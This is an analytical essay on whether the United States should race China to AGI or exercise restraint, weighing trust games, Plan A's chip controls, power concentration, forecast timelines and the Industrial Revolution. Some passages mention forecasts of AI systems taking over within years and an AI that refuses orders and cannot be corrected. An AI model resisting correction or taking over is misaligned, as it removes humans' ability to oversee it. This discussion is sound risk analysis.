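There is some evidence that China is racing to build AGI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The founder of the AI company DeepSeek has said he wants to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as an ultimate goal. Earlier that year the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels" by using distillation, which means training a model to imitate a better one.

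Much of this evidence fits ordinary competition just as well. Distillation helps a follower keep up but does little to help it overtake the leader. Chhabra also described a contest to spread each country's AI around the world, which is a race for customers and influence. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the world's future would presumably care less about these adoption targets.

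Rendall and colleagues also see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology in AI development that marked the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments have invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still move between countries, and that developers publish the weights of many frontier models. The reported travel advice has since weakened the point about researchers. The United States has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so it hasn't consistently acted as though it were in an arms race either.

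On the public evidence, China is more likely trying to keep up, become self-sufficient and sell its technology than trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret Chinese programme remains possible, but it would need huge numbers of scarce chips, and large data centres are visible in satellite images.

China's aims could change in response to American ones. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essay, argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" shows how this could happen. Many Americans remember 1991 as the year the Cold War ended peacefully, but China's leaders remember it as the year a ruling communist party lost its country, and they have spent decades trying to avoid the same fate.

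### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman think the race to AGI is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a country receives 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

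Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use less extreme numbers. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the value of mutual racing because it is dangerous, and the value of racing alone because a lead may not be decisive. At that stage, a country receives 3 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing is then never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their other arguments, that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation has its own benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, restraint would be better whenever *p* was above one half.

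They warn against relying heavily on their exact numbers. The required trust ranges from 11 per cent to complete certainty depending on payoffs that nobody has measured, so the games clarify the disagreement but don't settle it.

A shared interest in avoiding superintelligence may not be enough to make states keep a treaty against it. Katzke and Futerman expect rational states to have little reason to cheat on such a treaty. But in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons and had no system of inspections. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though these weapons endangered its own people too.

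### A rough comparison

A simple formula can combine the arguments about winning with the arguments about what happens afterwards. The chance that freedom survives is

P(win) × P(survives if won) + P(lose) × P(survives if lost).

Suppose a democracy that races has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and freedom survives 50 per cent of the time if the democracy wins and 20 per cent of the time if an autocracy wins. The overall chance that freedom survives is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. Now suppose restraint lowers the democracy's chance of winning to 60 per cent but gives it time to build better safeguards, so freedom survives 70 per cent of the time if it wins. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

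These inputs are only illustrative, and small changes can reverse the result. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which racing and restraint tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with racing | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Chance of winning with restraint | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Chance that freedom survives a victory won by racing | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Chance that freedom survives a victory won with restraint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
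| Chance that freedom survives defeat, the same for both | 0.20 | none |

Racing comes out ahead if freedom survives more than 57.5 per cent of the victories it brings, and no expert can tell that figure from the 50 per cent assumed here. Racing also comes out ahead if restraint lowers the chance of victory below 48 per cent. But even certain victory would only tie racing with restraint in this example, because half of those victories would end freedom. Restraint would still lead if defeat always ended freedom through the permanent dictatorship Aschenbrenner fears. The chance that freedom survives would then be 0.40 with racing and 0.42 with restraint.

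AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. If Chhabra is right about how much Chinese laboratories rely on distilling American models, the United States might lose less of its lead through restraint than he and Amodei fear. But China also does original research, and it could keep building data centres while America waited.

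Domestic safeguards would help either way. If better checks on the government raised the chance that freedom survived a victory by 10 percentage points, the overall chance that freedom survived would rise by 8 points under racing and 6 under restraint. Someone who believes the United States must race therefore has more reason than an advocate of restraint to want strong courts, independent auditors and divided control of military AI.

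The formula leaves out futures in which nobody wins. War or loss of control could ruin both sides, and racing probably makes either disaster more likely. An agreement could also produce a tie, in which neither side dominates. If restraint led to a tie half the time, and freedom survived 70 per cent of ties, restraint's total would rise from 0.50 to 0.60. This assumes that restraint does not itself create a dangerous power.

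### How restraint can concentrate power

Someone has to enforce a pause. At first, inspectors might need to visit only a few giant data centres. As chips and training methods improved, smaller computers could train dangerous models, and inspectors would need access to universities and ordinary businesses too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which explains a proposal for slower AI development, acknowledges that stopping this progress entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". A pause with an exemption for the military could be worse for freedom than no pause, because the government's AI would improve while everyone else's stood still.

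Licensing lets an official decide who may build AI. Naam, who was born under a dictatorship in Egypt, compares current proposals to a papal order of 1501, in which the pope conceded that printing could be useful but claimed full control over the presses. England's Licensing Act of 1662 similarly allowed only about 20 master printers and permitted searches for illegal presses. After Parliament let the law lapse in 1695, newspapers multiplied. A licence for AI could come with published criteria and a right of appeal, as a licence to sell medicines does. But a president could still use any discretion in the law to reward friendly companies.

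A single state project would concentrate power most directly, because no rival would be left to expose or resist its leader. Even if the project were run well, everyone else would be unable to resist it.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead proposed that rival states restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay such projects, but not permanently, since better algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If cyberattacks stopped working, states could carry out the threat only with missiles. The proposal would also give intelligence agencies a large role in deciding how far AI could advance, and legislatures usually learn of covert operations late, if at all.

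### Spreading AI widely

Naam would rather spread AI widely than rely on anyone's restraint. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet, not nuclear weapons. He wants many companies and open-weight developers to compete and to use their models to check one another's, which might reveal a model that has a hidden flaw or serves its owner's political interests. The think tank CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also states that open-weight models can prevent concentration, but adds that they require strong defences against misuse.

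A bleaker argument is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whoever built it and even if it obeyed its owners perfectly. Democracy depends on a balance in which no person or group can defeat all the others. If the head of a government laboratory controlled a superintelligence, Congress could not make that person obey its orders, the army would lose if the president sent it to take the laboratory, and elections could continue only if that person allowed them.

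On this view, wide distribution would help only if many people controlled AI at every stage of its development and no new generation of AI could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Naam's proposal addresses the first condition but can't guarantee the second. The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will improve, since older models could hold a new one in check only if it was not too far ahead.

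The other possible escape is an AI that protects democracy and refuses any order to violate people's rights. Its makers would have to prevent anyone from removing that commitment, but then no one could correct the makers' mistakes. An AI built in 1900 to preserve American democracy as it then existed might have stopped most women from gaining the vote.

Naam says he would reconsider if he came to believe a model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself. That is a fair test, but a society might learn that a model poses such a risk only after its weights have been published, when nobody can recall them. Centralised control is also risky, because the people in charge may refuse to give up power once the danger has passed. Naam's approach seems safer for freedom with today's ordinary models, but it is much harder to defend for a model that could help a small group cause mass deaths.

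### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a middle course called "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's team, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier written the well-known forecast *AI 2027*. According to Rodriguez and Cox's account of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, he wants slower and more transparent development to give researchers time to make AI controllable, and societies time to share its benefits and stop a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

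Under the plan, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, reports the team's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. China might agree because it is behind, and an enforced tie would suit it better than a race it expected to lose.

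The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a lot of computing power. A country with two million advanced chips could hide 30,000. The team calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with hidden chips. The team therefore wants the two countries to use the delay within a decade or two, before someone succeeds in secret or the agreement collapses. Arms-control agreements often collapse. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026.

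Verification may be harder than some critics of racing expected. Katzke and Futerman cite research that found arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from civilian ones, and when the technology is not deeply integrated into the economy. They thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to hundreds of millions of people, often from the same data centres. Plan A addresses this by putting nearly all advanced chips under inspection, which makes cheating harder but brings much more of the economy under the agreement.

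Plan A deliberately assumes that the American government makes only good choices, in order to show what success would require. But a demagogue in charge of the same system could decide which companies and universities received computing power. China's government, which isn't accountable to voters, would be a partner. Inspections would let each government see what the other was doing, but the public wouldn't necessarily find out. Plan A could protect freedom better than a race only if American courts and legislatures could oversee the people running the plan.

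### Control by several democracies

Several democracies could share control, so that one bad election would not be enough to put superintelligence in an autocrat's hands. Suppose five countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under an aspiring autocrat. If one country controls the system alone, there is a 10 per cent chance that an autocrat gets it. If any major use requires the consent of three of the five, the chance that autocrats hold at least three votes is about 0.9 per cent.

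Yoshua Bengio instead proposed a network of separate laboratories in 2023. With five laboratories in five countries, the chance that at least one falls under an autocrat is 41 per cent, but the others would still have comparable AI to resist with. Separate laboratories are therefore better if defenders can recover from an attack, while shared control is better if a single misuse could be catastrophic. Neither calculation holds if the same political movement wins power in several countries at once, as has happened before.

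A voting rule also does little if one member can ignore it. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Three years later, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from most American nuclear research even though British scientists had helped build the bomb. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement. The bombs and factories were in the United States, so Britain could only protest and start building its own bombs.

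An AI coalition would face the same problem if nearly all the chips were in the United States. Its members would need some way to stop the system themselves, for example by keeping essential hardware in several countries or requiring cryptographic keys from more than one government. The United States would have the least reason to accept such limits while it believed it was winning the race.

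## Do the arguments depend on when AGI arrives?

The choice between racing and restraint seems most urgent to people who expect AGI soon. Forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century and beyond, and some critics doubt that AGI will ever arrive. But some of the seven claims concern tools that already exist, so they apply even if those critics are right. Others depend less on when AGI arrives than on takeoff speed.

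### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026 because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. After studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, its researchers estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought AI's help with research explained most of the change. But METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic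 redacted it, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind Plan A, reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, they also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

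These forecasts rely heavily on judgement. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model had impressed him. He now thought such an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, down from his earlier estimate of three.

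Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November. In the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, he sees a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months. He stresses that any number for such an event is a subjective opinion. In two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two thirds, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In an interview that Mowshowitz (2026) summarised, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He expects progress to slow eventually, but told his audience there was "really no evidence" that this would happen in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI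 development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Mother Jones notes that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly think it is years rather than months away.

Other forecasts give much later dates. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, he argues for "broad timelines", which spread the probability over many years, and warns against treating uncertainty as permission to carry on as usual. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050. The survey took place before METR's report, and the institute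 has said that recent test results suggest the median expert underestimates progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the tests because their designers prefer tasks with clear answers, whereas real work is messy. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks at work than the fast forecasts assume. At OpenAI, the gap between those forecasts and actual use widened from June to October 2026.

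Different definitions explain some of this disagreement. The expert panel's AGI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. But Lifland and colleagues think such an AI would soon lead to AI that could do all white-collar work, so the definitions cannot explain a gap of more than 20 years.

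### Why speed can matter more than the date

Congressional elections are two years apart. At METR's estimated rate, AI would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 3.8 years. Christiano thinks automated research could compress ten years of progress into one. At that rate, AI would make 20 years of progress between elections.

Knowing the date in advance would not solve this problem. A country certain that AGI would arrive in 2045 could pass laws and train inspectors beforehand. But if AI then went far beyond human level within months, the laws might cover the wrong systems and the inspectors might not understand the new ones.

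Still, a slow takeoff is probably more likely if AGI arrives late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI can improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these and companies will probably automate it early, so a later intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on building factories, which is slower. Second, if each improvement is hard to find, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to move beyond it. AGI could still arrive late and then improve abruptly.

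### The seven claims in three scenarios

The table assumes that an early AGI would improve quickly and a late one more slowly. Each cell gives a verdict and the premise it depends on.

| Claim | AGI within a few years | AGI after decades | No AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public oversight weakens | Holds: AI improves faster than legislatures can act | Weakens: legislatures have time, if they use it | Weakens: the race becomes a less convincing excuse |
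| AI providers gain political power | Holds: a leader can pull away before rivals copy it | Weakens: rivals can catch up, unless customers are locked in | Weakens: customers still depend on providers, but can replace them more easily |
| Workers lose bargaining power | Holds: automation outpaces investment | Holds eventually: machines can do nearly every task | Weakens: many tasks still require people |
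| Governments need citizens less | Weakens at first: ministries and armies take years to automate | Holds: AI already does much of the state's work | Fails: the state still needs most people's work |
| Repression becomes cheaper | Holds: existing AI is enough | Holds: existing AI is enough | Holds: existing AI is enough |
| Demagogues gain an advantage | Holds: people lose work before help reaches them | Weakens: help has time to arrive | Weakens: persuasion and job losses stay closer to today's scale |
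| A small group seizes power | Holds: one group gets far ahead before safeguards exist | Weakens: opponents have comparable AI | Fails: plotters still need many helpers |

Only the claim about repression holds regardless of when, or whether, AGI arrives. In 2025, OpenAI was already selling a model cheap enough to use for reading a whole country's messages, and Chinese police had been buying facial recognition for years. AGI could make repression cheaper still by replacing the investigators who follow up on what the software finds. People who doubt that AGI is coming have at least as much reason to want limits on surveillance as people who expect it.

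The claim about citizens may be stronger if AGI comes late. Forethought expects that if companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, few governments will have adopted much AI by then. Those governments would still depend on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate before AI replaced them. After two decades of gradual adoption, AI might already collect taxes and staff ministries, so AGI would replace the last few people the government needed. This resembles gradual disempowerment, which requires no sudden leap in AI.

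The chance of a seizure of power depends on how far the plotters' AI is ahead of everyone else's, and on whether machines can use force for them. An early, fast takeoff could produce a big lead when there are still few robot soldiers, while a late, slow one could produce armies of robots when many organisations have similar AI. A late, fast takeoff, which the table leaves out, may be the most dangerous. If AGI came in 2045 and then improved abruptly, one group could gain a big lead in a country that had already automated its army.

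Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that her argument that a small group could gain extreme power does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because she expects significant gaps between developers' systems, and delays in deploying them, even without a massive explosion. Her central premise is that AI will be able to do most or all human work. At present, a billionaire who wants more done has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, he could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the AI.

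But if takeoff is slow, a lead of a few months gives only a small advantage in capability. Hadshar's argument then depends mainly on rich people running more copies of AI than everyone else, rather than better ones. A government could reduce that advantage with taxes, or by paying for public access to computing, as long as it acted before the rich gained control of the government. If AI never improved beyond its current level, Hadshar would worry only about moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her argument therefore requires AGI to arrive eventually, but doesn't depend on when.

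### Would later be safer?

Two Forethought researchers guessed the chance that fewer than 20 people will end up controlling nearly all the world's resources within about a century, assuming that AI does not take over. If companies fully automate AI research by 2027, one guessed 24 per cent and the other 20 per cent. If it happens by 2035, their guesses fall to 20 and 13.5 per cent, and if it happens by 2045, they rise to 25 and 20 per cent.

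The reasoning behind the higher set of guesses explains the dip. In each column, a country's part of the total risk is the chance that it gains a decisive strategic advantage multiplied by the chance that a tiny group then takes control.

| | By 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of a coup there if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
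| **American part of the risk** | about 19% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of extreme concentration if it does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Chinese part of the risk** | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The two parts add up to about 24, 20.5 and 27.5 per cent, close to the researcher's final guesses. On these numbers, delay hardly changes the total risk but moves most of it from the United States to China. American courts and legislatures would have time to prepare, and a slower takeoff would make a coup harder, but China would also have time to build its own advanced chips and use its industrial strength.

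For an American worried about a dictator at home, a later AGI looks much safer. For people in other countries, whether a later AGI is safer depends largely on the 50 per cent in the fifth row, which is a guess about how a foreign government would behave two decades from now. If that figure were 25 per cent, the total would be about 21 per cent for 2027 and 15 per cent for 2045, and a late AGI would clearly be safer. The researchers say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

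### Time to adapt or time to entrench

People who hope for slow progress usually argue that institutions need time to adapt. Forethought adds that a slower takeoff would let governments use AI to understand the problem and design solutions. It expects this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid, and it ranks concentrated power second among these dangers, after catastrophes such as pandemics. But powerful companies can use the same years to sign long contracts, influence elections and make themselves hard to replace.

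A slowdown in AI progress could give people time to adapt and still concentrate the market. CFG's *The future of AI* includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which AI stops improving much around 2027. Most people have time to adapt, and open-source models keep prices low. But investors withdraw their money, many start-ups fail, and only the biggest companies, which already have large market shares and close ties to business and government, can survive the crash.

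The Industrial Revolution is the best-known real case. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, wages rose 123 per cent, faster than output per worker. Historians dispute the early figures, and Gregory Clark's estimates show wages recovering sooner. Even by his estimates, many workers waited decades for a substantial share of the gains.

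Powerful people used the early decades to their advantage. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800. In 1815, the landowners who dominated Parliament restricted grain imports, which kept bread expensive and their rents high. In 1819, cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd demanding parliamentary reform and killed more than ten people.

Parliament adapted later. It repealed the ban on unions in 1824 and the grain laws in 1846. It gave the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867, and to many in the countryside in 1884. A girl who started work in a cotton mill at the age of eight in 1800 would have been 75 at the time of the 1867 reform, which did not give women the vote.

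So slow progress gave Britain's rulers time to protect their position, then gave workers time to challenge it. The order matters for AI because British workers kept their leverage while they waited. Factories, mines and railways needed millions of them, so their strikes were costly and their threats of unrest were credible. If AI gradually did more of people's work, those who waited for reform would lose leverage each year.

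The comparison therefore cannot show that wages and political rights would recover after AGI, because no machine in Britain at the time could replace workers in general. It is also weak evidence about a fast takeoff, since even the quickest of these reforms took decades. The link between industrialization and voting rights is uncertain too. In 1867 the Conservatives and Liberals were also competing for new supporters, so industrial workers did not win the reform through economic leverage alone.

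Time seems to help the public most when people have the power to use it. American states have already passed many AI laws, while companies have spent heavily to elect friendlier legislators. An extra decade would probably help more if voters, unions and courts gained some control over AI at the start.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as normal technology" is the most developed account of how AI could be important without causing abrupt change. Despite the name, they think AI could transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

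*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a July lecture by Narayanan, describes four stages: developers improve a model's capabilities, companies turn it into products, early users learn how to work with them, and organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and left everything else in place, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop factories that used electricity well, because owners had to rearrange the machines and change how they hired and trained people.

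Narayanan concludes that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a claim about deployment, so it could be true even if a company built AGI next year. If deployment were slow, workers would keep their bargaining power for much longer, and governments would need citizens for much longer. Slow deployment gives less protection against a coup, because plotters need to control only a few critical systems and do not have to reorganise the economy.

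Narayanan makes an exception for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. METR's report suggests that something like this may be starting at Anthropic, though people still direct the research. But METR measured progress inside a laboratory, and his argument is mainly about the world outside it. If Anthropic developed software twice as fast, a hospital would not necessarily buy, test and learn to use it twice as fast.

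AI can damage democracy even if it is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original 2025 essay that, in that case, mass surveillance, concentrated power and democratic backsliding become far more important than the catastrophes that dominate the AI safety debate. Two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental doom take a similar position in Breakthrough Journal. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that human misuse of AI deserves more attention than machines with their own aims.

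The same essay reports a suspicion that the industry's leaders want to slow down because they have spent enormous sums on "a race that none can win". It does not endorse this theory, which would be hard to prove. But a race can do harm even if no company can win it.

### What a failed race would leave behind

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. By late 1961, American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the supposed gap was not the only reason for building them.

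An AGI race would be even harder to call off, because satellites could count missiles but no photograph could prove that AGI was impossible. Developers could keep saying that AGI was a few years away, and officials could keep using that claim as a reason to postpone regulation. In CFG's scenario, talk of an AI arms race fades once governments decide that AI will not give anyone a decisive military edge. That seems plausible, though companies would still compete for customers and could still portray regulation as helping China.

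Some of the legal changes are temporary or easy to reverse. The European Union has only postponed its duties on high-risk AI, and a new American president could revoke Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Colorado's weaker AI law would remain until the state's legislators changed it. A federal law overriding state AI laws would be harder to reverse, because repealing it would take a new majority in both houses and probably the president's signature. Congress has not yet passed such a law, so this effect of the race can still be avoided.

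Debts could give failed companies political power. Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion equal about 25 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. Its revenue has been growing extremely fast, so it may be able to afford them. If growth stopped, the losses could spread to cloud companies, lenders and pension funds, and a government might feel it had to help.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of AI chips, then said that the company was not seeking such a guarantee. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that other companies would replace any that failed. His argument is strong if one company fails, but weaker if the whole industry borrowed against the same expectation.

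The public might benefit from the infrastructure left behind by an AI crash. After the telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001, much of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused for years, and cheap capacity later helped internet companies grow. AI chips become outdated much faster than cable, so abandoned data centres would be less useful. Power plants and grid connections would last longer, but local customers might have to pay for them through their electricity bills.

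Surveillance systems would probably survive best, because they work without AGI and the agencies that own them want to keep them. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that ICE's facial-recognition app stores its photographs for 15 years, including those of American citizens. Even when a legislature cancels a system, parts of it may continue elsewhere. In 2003 Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching enormous collections of personal records. Several of its components moved to an office at the NSA's headquarters and continued under different names.
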